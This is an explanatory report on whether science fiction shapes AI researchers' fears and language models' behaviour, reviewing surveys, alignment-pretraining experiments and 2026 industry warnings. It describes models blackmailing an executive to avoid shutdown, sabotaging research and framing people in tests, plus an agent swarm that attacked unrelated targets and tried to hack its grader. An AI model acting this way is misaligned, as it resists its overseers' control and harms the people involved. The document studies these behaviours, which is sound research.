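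Some of the vocabulary has ties to science fiction. Gao and a colleague, Jason Wolfe, write of an "intelligence explosion", the phrase Good used in 1965 when he recommended taking science fiction seriously. Walker Smith of Meta agrees with Hassabis that we are in the "foothills of the singularity", and the novelist Vinge did much to popularise the term "singularity". Someone can therefore absorb an idea that passed through science-fiction circles without reading the novels, and a search for film titles would miss that influence. The history of these terms doesn't settle whether AI will improve itself rapidly.

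The strongest comments describe the writers' own work. Alex Cloud, who works at Anthropic, wrote code by hand a year ago and now gives high-level instructions to Claude, the company's AI model, which runs the experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining there, writes that the models do more of the work every month and that this has significantly sped up progress. Both are direct observations that AI is helping to build AI, but they are much weaker evidence that people will lose control of the results. Joseph claims only that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society".

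Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google comes closer to the question of control, writing that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well "when it matters". The coin experiment illustrates this problem. We can't infer from this gap in knowledge how probable a disaster is.

Not all the commenters were alarmed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks good outcomes are the most likely. An anonymous Meta employee signed but complained that people have exaggerated the models' advanced hacking abilities. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories also disagree about the remedy. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if governments handle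 it carelessly, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many employees expect a catastrophe.

### The warnings of September 2026

Amodei's two reasons are both recent developments. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their more capable successors. He believes this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

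The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have been catastrophic. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The catastrophe he describes is far short of extinction, although he expects the possible damage to grow if AI becomes more powerful without guardrails.

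The extrapolation's weak point is that it assumes misalignment stays constant while capability rises. Developers will try to correct the fault that the incident exposed, and they may succeed, or they may suppress only the behaviour they noticed. Amodei calls the swarm "fanatically devoted", which makes the agents sound like the villains of a novel, but his argument relies on a record of what they did rather than on stories about robot uprisings. If that record were wrong, he would lose his main example.

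Amodei's position has also changed in a way that fiction explains poorly. He writes that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He now wants to slow down because current models have faults that researchers can study. Well-known films about dangerous machines were just as available in 2023, so they do little to explain the change. In Part 2, however, he dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, so the incidents of 2026 can explain why he now proposes slowing down but not why he first became concerned.

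Coxon's warning is more extreme and gives less evidence. He predicted superhuman systems that can "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which printed the thread in Turkish, he expects this soon because he and his colleagues have watched progress in these areas at first hand and it is not slowing down. That makes him a useful witness to how quickly the models are improving, but his experience of training them gives him only partial authority to forecast whether they will keep improving until they can hack anything.

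Coxon also wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before about 2030. Later in the thread he said that many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed the risks to civilisation, whereas Anthropic understands them well. The two remarks are hard to reconcile if the first applies to everyone in the industry. He is reporting what he heard from colleagues, and worried researchers may talk mostly to each other.

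*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The Los Angeles Times gives two different periods for his 10% estimate. The article refers to the next decade, which would run to 2036, while the summary at the top refers to this decade, which has about four years left. The same 10% chance is a less urgent warning if it is spread over the longer period.

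*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports support from Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016. Christiano said he now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His statement supports only part of what Coxon said, because humanity could lose control without dying out.

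### Sincerity and self-interest

Many critics of these warnings focus more on money than on films. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports reactions to Amodei's essay ranging from complaints that pacing is nowhere near enough to suspicion that he was marketing Anthropic before it sold shares to the public. Outlook India notes that the company had already filed a confidential draft with US regulators, the first formal step towards such a sale. Quartz wrote that *The Adolescence of Technology* read partly as a "positioning statement". Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described the proposal for pacing as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

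These suspicions are reasonable. A company that says its product may soon be able to hack anything is also advertising the product's power. Regulation could also favor a large company, which can afford to follow rules that smaller rivals can't. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, meaning the use of regulation for a company's own benefit. He also argues that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Either a sincere or a calculating person could design the plan that way so that competitors would accept it.

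Anthropic's strategy makes the two motives especially hard to separate. In Part 2 Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts responsible practices, attracts staff and customers because of them, and so pushes its competitors to follow. He believes this works better when the company is ahead. If he is right, commercial success helps Anthropic make AI safer, so almost anything that helps the business also counts as helping its mission. He writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for that mission. This would be good evidence of sincerity if outsiders could confirm how much it gave up.

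Coxon anticipated the accusation and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes his claim that executives and senior researchers choose careful words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. The cynics think insiders exaggerate their fear in public, while Coxon thinks they play it down, and outsiders can't observe the private conversations. An anonymous Anthropic employee who commented on the July letter complained that many politicians and other outsiders still think the capabilities themselves "might be marketing".

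People's sacrifices are better evidence of their beliefs than their statements. Coxon left his job and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, which would hurt both of his former employers. Hubinger still works for Anthropic, but a company trying to reassure investors would be unlikely to announce that it has no plan. In akrolsmir's copy of the July letter, 267 of the 1,134 signatories are anonymous, so they could not have gained public credit by signing, though they may still have had a financial interest in how their companies do.

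The marketing explanation therefore fits the chief executives better than it fits the employees. Employees can have other reasons to want the danger to be real, since it would make a safety researcher's work matter more, but a person may sincerely believe something that also suits them. Coxon's explanation for why worried people keep building AI is that Anthropic's staff expect nobody else to behave responsibly, so they think they must build it first.

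## What do studies show about researchers' reading and fiction's effect on belief?

There are very few studies of what AI researchers read, and most studies of whether fiction changes views of AI have tested the general public. Together, these studies show that stories are part of researchers' working lives, but they do not show that stories make researchers expect more danger.

### What twenty AI researchers said about their reading

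In the pilot study *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard (2022) interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading. When sharing news of the study with other scholars, McCarty (2022) noted in *AI & SF?* that people had remarked on the link between AI and science fiction for decades, but hardly anyone had collected evidence on it.

In the interviews, researchers described literature as playing a role in six areas: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking and the modelling of future societies. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) gives examples of each. On research focus, an interviewee who works on network technology said that when William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, a novel about hackers, came out, it made his team think about a cooler interface, though it didn't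 give them their research ideas. A researcher in affective computing, which deals with human emotion, said that Agatha Christie's detective stories had improved her understanding of how people behave.

Dillon warns that claims of direct influence are rarely as clear as they seem. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story, as people often say. One of his novels did lead Marvin Minsky to spend six months with scientists at a US national laboratory, trying unsuccessfully to design a pulley that would haul things into space.

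Dillon cites a researcher who wanted to become an expert in cognitive robotics largely because of Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and who wanted to be the real Susan Calvin, Asimov's robot psychologist. Fiction also helps hold the research community together. A major AI research centre in the UK named two of its communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a signal that she ought to read them. Dillon points out that shared references can also exclude people, especially if most of the favourite stories are by white Anglo-American men, as the interviews suggest.

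The interviewees drew on much more than science fiction when they discussed ethics. One said Andrei Tarkovsky's films had helped with thinking about minds in ways that philosophy had not, and another credited Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* with cultivating an ethical self-consciousness. When they discussed the societies their research could lead to, they mostly cited science fiction, including Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy and Banks's Culture novels. They also named the Bloomsbury group, the circle of English writers and artists around Virginia Woolf, as a model for life after work.

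Imagining future societies is the use of fiction closest to forecasting, so Yudkowsky's complaint that a story makes a single outcome vivid applies most to it. But none of Dillon's examples of this use involves machines taking over. A researcher who relied on these works would be more likely to picture a comfortable future than a massacre.

Interviewees mentioned the frightening films mainly when discussing science communication. Many discussed *Frankenstein*, *The Terminator*, *Star Wars* and similar stories, which they have to know because the public knows them. Some use a film as an example, while others use it as a starting point to explain why it is "in no way representative of the science". A researcher who mentions *The Terminator* in a public lecture may therefore be rejecting its portrayal of the science, so the mention does not necessarily show that the film influenced them. But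 Dillon says these narratives do sometimes influence researchers.

The study shows that all six uses occur, but not how common they are. If ten people in a random sample of twenty had named Asimov, the true share among AI researchers could still be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The interviewees also relied on memory, sometimes of their childhood.

Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, assembled the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to trace how literature influenced his life and work. Letters and notes written at the time are better evidence than recollections, but archival research is slow, and this study covers only one researcher.

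### Science fiction in research papers

Counting references in published work covers many more people than interviews can. For *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018) searched the full text of 5,812 papers for six spellings of "science fiction". The papers came from the main proceedings of CHI, the leading conference in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines.

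The search found 83 papers published between 1982 and 2017. The team read them all and set aside 31 that mentioned science fiction only trivially, such as by quoting someone looking for science-fiction books online. The remaining 52 made up fewer than one in a hundred of the papers searched. The team sorted these 52 by research theme, and ten concerned robots and AI.

| Theme | Papers | An example of how authors used science fiction |
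|---|---|---|
| Design theory | 16 | Placing imaginary products in the world of *1984* or *A Clockwork Orange* |
| Human-robot interaction and AI | 10 | Taking a title from HAL's refusal to obey in *2001*, for a paper on conflict between people and software agents |
| New forms of interaction | 9 | Borrowing the folding of space in *Dune* for a way of viewing distant parts of a display together |
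| Visions of computing | 9 | Mentioning the talking car in *Knight Rider* in a study of partly automated driving |
| Changing or extending the human body | 8 | Citing *Doctor Who* and *The Terminator* in a history of devices that people insert into their bodies |

The *Dune* paper is the clearest case of influence because it states that the novel inspired its technique. A user can still judge whether the technique works without having read the book. The AI papers that Jordan and colleagues quote make lighter use of fiction. Two of them introduce their subject by observing that robots which once existed only in fiction are becoming real. The paper that quotes HAL also cites Asimov's rule that robots must obey people, to introduce the question of what happens when a machine refuses. None of the quoted passages offers a story as evidence that AI will escape human control.

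Vinge sat on a 1992 CHI panel with other novelists and computing researchers. Their published discussion had nine references to science fiction, among the most in Jordan and colleagues' collection of 83 papers, 51 of which mentioned it only once. References became more common over time, with 37 of the 52 relevant papers dating from 2010 or later. However, Jordan and colleagues didn't adjust for the number of papers published each year, so the increase may partly reflect a bigger conference.

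These figures probably understate fiction's influence. The search would have missed a paper that discussed *The Terminator* without naming the genre, and Jordan and colleagues suspect that authors acknowledge only a fraction of what inspires them. Doubts about science fiction's legitimacy may be one reason. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction, AI and robots, describes a 2024 survey of 194 employees by Francesca Zoccarato and colleagues. They concluded that many people don't use science fiction as a source of ideas at work because they doubt that their institution would consider it legitimate. Scientists writing for peer reviewers are probably at least as cautious about mentioning it.

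Omar Mubin, who worked on the CHI study, also led a search of the computing literature for eighteen famous fictional robots. According to Pintér, Mubin's team found 121 mentions in 102 papers. The robots appeared more often in philosophical papers than in technical ones, and more often with dystopian elements than with utopian ones. So computing authors associate fictional robots with danger, but mostly when discussing what machines mean for people, and less when reporting how a machine behaves.

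### Does fiction change what people believe about AI?

Several surveys have compared how much science fiction people watch with how they feel about AI. Pintér describes one of the best samples, 1,541 adults chosen to represent the United States, whom Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed in 2015. Respondents rated how often they watched science fiction on television and in the cinema on a seven-point scale. Those who watched more tended to be more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. The relationship was moderate and remained after Liang and Lee controlled for demographic differences. About 26% of American adults reported a medium or high level of fear.

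This fits the theory that films frighten people, but people who already worried about robots may also have chosen to watch films about them.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to testing cause and effect. In a 2013 survey experiment, they asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human decision. They tested whether the wording of the question or a reminder of science fiction changed people's answers. Neither made a significant difference. But people who watched a lot of science fiction were much more likely to oppose the weapons, particularly if they had just been thinking about the genre. Viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* were also more likely than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek* to oppose them.

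The difference between the two audiences is tentative evidence that films affect belief, because a general interest in technology would not explain it. But taste might explain it, since gloomy people may prefer gloomy films. People can also oppose such weapons because of what they think armies should do, without expecting machines to rebel.

In a nationally representative American survey published in 2022, Paul Brewer and colleagues found that how much science fiction people watched did not by itself predict whether they supported AI. Fans who followed technology news were more supportive, while fans who often talked about technology with other people were less so. These results suggest that a story's effect depends on what else a person hears. They don't contradict Liang and Lee, who measured fear, because a person can be afraid of AI and still want companies to develop it.

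An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, with James Bingaman as lead author, did change people's support for developing or banning AI. They presented AI either as a source of social progress or as a Pandora's box, using text and pictures, some of them from films. Pintér infers that films could fundamentally affect public acceptance of AI, but this goes further than the evidence. Participants read an argument with a picture beside it, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an entire film would have the same effect, or whether any effect would last.

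People can also mention a story without believing it. Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger ran 20 focus groups in Britain, followed by 45 interviews, on genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Participants often referred to science fiction, but many did so ironically or critically, as shorthand for a view they already held. Kitzinger later argued that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, blaming films for the public's fears so that they can avoid discussing the risks people worry about. She also noticed a double standard in which scientists consider fiction harmful to the public but inspiring to themselves.

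The science-fiction objection treats AI researchers as a gullible audience, but very little of the evidence tests them. The closest group in Pintér's review is 128 engineering students, whom Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini questioned after showing them science-fiction films and giving them an article on robots. Nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. But Kumar and Rukmini didn't report what the students had believed beforehand, so the films may have had no effect. They also didn't compare science-fiction fans with other students.

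Fiction may have a weaker effect on specialists. Ulrike Bruckenberger and colleagues found that science fiction had given people both high hopes and fears about robots, but that people adjusted their expectations to what they saw when they met a real robot designed to move around city streets. AI researchers work with real systems every day, so they may adjust their expectations in the same way. When *Science* magazine had AI experts rate well-known AI films for realism in 2015, the scores were mixed and rather low, so experts don't seem to treat these films as accurate depictions of AI.

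That protection is limited, however, because researchers can correct a false idea of what current systems do by working with them, but nobody has worked with a machine that can outplan humanity.

### A survey that would connect reading with risk

None of these studies appears to have covered both what AI researchers read and how much danger they expect. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard studied reading, while Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 about how they make sense of AI, including whether to slow its development. The interview topics in that study, *Method, Mind, and Morality*, came from newspaper articles and Twitter posts because the researchers were interested in public debate, not leisure reading. *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research* (Jordan, 2018) describes plans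 to analyse another 1,400 computing papers and later to interview researchers about why they cite science fiction or avoid it. Those interviews could reveal influence that doesn't show up in the papers, but they would not connect it to estimates of risk.

A survey could link AI researchers' reading to their beliefs about risk with fairly little extra work, because other surveys already ask them for the probability of extinction and could add questions about fiction. It would have to ask about extinction and lesser catastrophes separately, with a date for each. The questions on fiction would need to cover what people read and watched, at what age, and whether it was hopeful or frightening. They should also cover literature other than science fiction, since some of Dillon's interviewees learned more from Christie or Flaubert than from stories about robots.

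The survey would also have to measure how well each respondent knows the technical arguments. Self-ratings would not be enough, so it could ask respondents to explain, for instance, why a system with a harmless goal might resist being switched off. Half the respondents should give their risk estimates before the questions about fiction and half afterwards, because Young and Carpenter's results suggest that thinking about the genre can affect people's answers.

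A survey would need far more than twenty people to detect a weak relationship. A correlation measures the strength of a relationship, and is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if they move together perfectly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a weak correlation of 0.1 at the usual standard of significance, a survey needs about 780 people. For a correlation of 0.2, it needs about 190. A survey of twenty people would be likely to detect only a very strong correlation, of about 0.6 or higher.

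The survey might find that researchers who grew up on frightening science fiction give higher risk estimates. If that difference disappeared among researchers who know the arguments equally well, the most likely explanation would be that fiction led some of them to study the subject and what they learned worried them. If the difference remained, fiction might be biasing their judgement, though an anxious temperament could still explain both the reading and the estimates. Comparing fans of hopeful stories with fans of frightening ones would help, because both groups like imagining advanced machines.

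Ruling out temperament would require an experiment. It could randomly assign AI researchers to read a frightening story, a hopeful one or something unrelated, and record their risk estimates beforehand, immediately afterwards and six months later. Pintér notes that the field lacks experiments, long-term studies and comparisons between the public and professionals. Such an experiment would still test only the effect of one story read in adulthood, while the influence critics have in mind usually began at about age fourteen.

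## Do AI companies think stories about AI change how their models behave?

Anthropic says that stories about AI change how its models behave, and OpenAI takes the idea seriously enough to have tested it. Nobody has randomly assigned stories to AI researchers, but developers can run a similar experiment on language models by training otherwise identical models on different text and comparing the results.

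In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large amount of text. To predict stories well, it has to learn something about how different kinds of characters tend to act. In fiction, a computer that discovers a plan to switch it off usually resists. A model that has learned this pattern might follow it when it is running a company's email account and finds a message about its own replacement, even if it has no fear of being switched off.

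Developers then use further training (post-training) to turn this text predictor into an assistant with a stable character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) builds on the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker and that post-training assembles the assistant from parts of them. Some of those parts could come from fictional computers. Others could come from non-fiction, since internet text includes plenty of discussion of AI risk, as OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out. Researchers use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for misbehavior caused by training a model on descriptions of AI misbehaving.

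### The blackmail test of 2025

Most of the public discussion concerns a test that Anthropic ran in 2025. Anthropic gave a language model a goal and control of the email system at a fictional company, Summit Bridge. The emails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4, then a new Anthropic model, often threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Fortune covered the behaviour in May 2025 in Nolan's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*.

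Anthropic also tried scenarios of this kind on other companies' models, testing sixteen models in all. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives blackmail rates of 96% for both Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Since models from five companies behaved alike, a quirk in Anthropic's training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The companies all pretrain on internet text, but they also use similar post-training methods, so the similar rates don't show that the stories caused the behavior.

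These rates don't measure how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. The test's designers gave each model a motive, a secret and the means to use it, and Anthropic says it has not seen the behaviour in real deployments.

### Anthropic's three hypotheses

A year later Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, described Anthropic's attempt to find out why Claude had done this. They began with three hypotheses:

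1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
2. Another part of post-training, such as the part that improves the model's abilities, had generalised badly.
3. Safety training had gaps, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think gaps in safety training were largely responsible. The great majority of Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chat, without the tools an AI agent uses to act. In the blackmail test, the model was an agent with an email account, and little in its safety training resembled that.

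Kutasov and colleagues also measured misalignment during reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards a model for preferred behaviour. Misalignment fell as this training went on, even in a comparison model that had received no special documents. If the safety training encouraged blackmail, more of it should have increased misalignment. But they tested only training tasks that target harmlessness, and training for ability might have a different effect. The result is therefore decent evidence against the first hypothesis but weak evidence against the second.

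Another experiment changed the name of the AI in the scenario. It used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, and a different test, in which the model could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI character had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In their view, safety training has taught it how Claude behaves, but it relies on expectations from pretraining for any other AI character.

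The name comparison is good evidence that the effect of safety training was partly tied to one character. It doesn't show which pretraining text the model learned the underlying behaviour from. Novels and news reports often describe people blackmailing one another, so a model could have learned blackmail from those without reading any stories about computers.

The model's stated reasoning alone also doesn't show whether it worked out how to achieve its goal or reproduced a familiar scene from fiction. In one excerpt, a model with the goal of serving American interests reasoned that it couldn't do so if it were decommissioned. Instrumental convergence predicts this reasoning, but a screenwriter might also write it for a computer facing shutdown.

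### Stories about well-behaved AI

To change the model's expectations, Anthropic had language models write stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories were clearly fictional and not specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues took a pretrained model, trained it on 14 million tokens of these stories as though they were more pretraining text, and then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training. It misbehaved significantly less often in the tests than a comparison model that was not trained on the stories.

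A larger dataset, which combined stories with documents explaining and discussing the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents may have caused much of that drop. A separate comparison gives better evidence about the effect of fiction. When the team added about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to its existing datasets, blackmail and other misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI handling difficult conversations calmly and narrated its thoughts. The team doesn't know whether that psychological detail matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have the same effect.

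Other training worked very well without such stories. Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of near-copies of the test in which the assistant behaved properly. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and expanding that dataset to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

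The same improvement came from only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Nobody in these conversations threatened to shut the assistant down, and it had no chance to blackmail anyone. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of behaviour than the models trained on near-copies of the test. Anthropic had already seen the weakness of near-copies in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored near zero for blackmail after such training but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than its successors.

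### Was science fiction the original source?

Anthropic's experiments show that adding certain stories to a model's training makes it behave better in these tests. The company infers from this and from the name comparison that the bad behaviour came from stories. But the added stories could improve behaviour even if earlier stories hadn't caused the problem. The advice conversations weaken the inference further, because they worked at least as well without portraying a fictional AI.

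Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction, and they list several findings that they can't fully explain. They don't report a direct test of this, which would require Anthropic to pretrain one model with stories of rogue machines and another without them, give both the same post-training, and run the blackmail test on each.

Anthropic was less cautious on social media. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes its post on X, where the company says it believes "the original source of the behaviour" was internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The post omits "most likely", although "believe" still signals some doubt. Its claim is also broader, because internet text includes news reports, forum arguments and research papers on AI safety,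 so the post could be right even if science fiction contributed very little.

Press reports combined the firmer wording with the narrower cause. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (Ars Technica, 2026) attributed to Anthropic the view that the misalignment was "primarily the result" of such text. The Next Web's headline states that Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories, but the article calls this explanation plausible and possibly incomplete. The article also describes the corrective stories as putting AI characters in the same kind of predicament as the test scenario, whereas Kutasov and colleagues stress that their stories did not target that scenario.

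Futurism's *Blame Game* was more cynical and accused Anthropic of blaming the internet at large. Anthropic does have an interest in tracing the behaviour to other people's writing, since it chose what to train Claude on. But in the explanation it favours, Anthropic also blames its own safety training for failing to cover AI agents.

### Pretraining experiments with and without text about AI

Researchers outside the big AI companies have come closest to running the missing experiment. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading commercial models have. The researchers trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a final stage called midtraining.

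One model was trained on ordinary text. For another, the team used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, which cut about 9% of the pretraining data. Further models were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The invented documents included research papers, news articles, passages of science fiction and film summaries.

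The team then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad course of action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The team used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents had not described. The table gives the share of bad choices. The last column covers the 2,671 questions again, after post-training and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

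| Text about AI in training | Situations the documents covered | Held-back situations | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour added only in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The fall from 45% to 31% is the best evidence that ordinary internet text about AI makes models behave worse. Everything the team removed was already on the web, so the result doesn't depend on invented documents. However, the filter removed factual discussion as well as fiction, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to stories. The filtered model still made many bad choices, which suggests that they have other sources too, though the filter may also have missed some text about AI.

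Adding bad examples throughout training had a surprisingly small effect at first. The rate of bad choices rose from 45% to 51%, but random guessing would produce 50%, so the model may only have become less consistent. The 67% rate when the examples were added late is more convincing because it is well above chance, and the rate was also high in situations the documents had not covered.

After post-training, the model that had seen examples of bad AI behaviour throughout pretraining made bad choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. This complicates Anthropic's explanation, because real science fiction is also scattered throughout pretraining rather than concentrated at the end. But filtering out text about AI also appeared to help, reducing bad choices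 after post-training from 34% to 28%. The training runs were too expensive to repeat, so the team could not check how much of this was chance.

The same researchers tested fiction separately and found little benefit. They rewrote public-domain novels to include a good AI, for example by giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful, steadfast AI companion. They also created 28,872 stories about a virtuous character identified by a special symbol. Both sets improved the models' choices much less than the documents describing AI in high-stakes situations did. Tice and colleagues think the stories may have contained too much plot and scenery, or the models may have been too small to apply lessons from everyday scenes to serious dilemmas. Anthropic's success with larger models and stories about ordinary conversations fits the second explanation, but the two groups used different stories and tests.

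Minder and colleagues also found that pretraining text can affect a finished model, but they didn't use stories about AI. They pretrained models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. Into about a tenth of the documents, they inserted short comments in which an assistant reflected in the first person on what it had just read, in light of a written constitution. The comments made up about 0.55% of the tokens. Models that received them from the beginning made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, but models that received them only at the end of pretraining did not improve.

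This conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding that late additions work nearly as well as early ones. The best timing may depend on the kind of text, since Minder and colleagues added an assistant's comments and Tice and colleagues added descriptions of AI. Minder and colleagues also found that the advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 in the 3-billion model. Results from small models may therefore underestimate the effect of early text on large ones, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

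### Does the effect survive later training?

Companies put their models through far more post-training than most of these experiments include. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 invented documents claiming that AI systems trained to be helpful, honest and harmless naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The model scored 77% on a test of compassion towards animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The comparison was uneven because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers. Even so, the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary, unrelated instruction training.

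In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested midtraining on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using up to a billion tokens. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. In one experiment, they midtrained a model on 190 million tokens of documents describing dispatchers who followed a fair-minded charter even when it cost more. They then trained it on 8,192 sample decisions in which the charter and the cheapest option always agreed. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

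That result supports the idea behind Anthropic's explanation. When later training leaves open how a model should behave, the model can follow descriptions of AI behavior in the documents it was trained on earlier. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect. Two models with identical later training adopted different values because they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

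But the effect was easy to undo. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still recite the charter and still endorsed it in conversation. If Claude's blackmail did come from old stories, the result suggests that a modest amount of relevant safety training could override them in situations like those it covers. It also suggests that Anthropic's good stories would give little protection against later training that rewarded bad behaviour even occasionally.

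The two companies' results differ on whether the effects of such documents last through further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but they tested this only with training tasks that themselves encouraged harmless behaviour. OpenAI's study, as Baines and colleagues summarise it, found that the effects tended to disappear when the model was trained to reason better. It also found no clear improvement in more realistic tests of chat and of AI agents. Baines and colleagues caution that the leading companies may have better methods than those they have made public.

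### Warnings as training text

If descriptions of dangerous AI make models more dangerous, the people who warn about AI may be adding to the problem. Tice and colleagues call this effect "self-fulfilling misalignment", a term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner, and list both fiction and technical papers on scheming AI systems as possible causes. They based some of their test questions on *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a narrative, in which an AI system plots to make its successor loyal to itself. Like a novel, that forecast could end up in a future model's training data.

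This feedback would not make the warnings false, since a model that copied blackmail from a thriller would harm its victim as much as one that worked it out alone. The experiments also give researchers little reason to stop publishing. In Tice and colleagues' tests, adding examples of good behaviour helped far more than removing discussion of AI. Many of those examples included open discussion of danger, because they described an AI that considered a harmful action, explained what was wrong with it and rejected it. Tice and colleagues still see a case for filtering some technical material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use it to infer when someone is watching.

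## What probability do AI researchers give to extinction, and can the figure be trusted?

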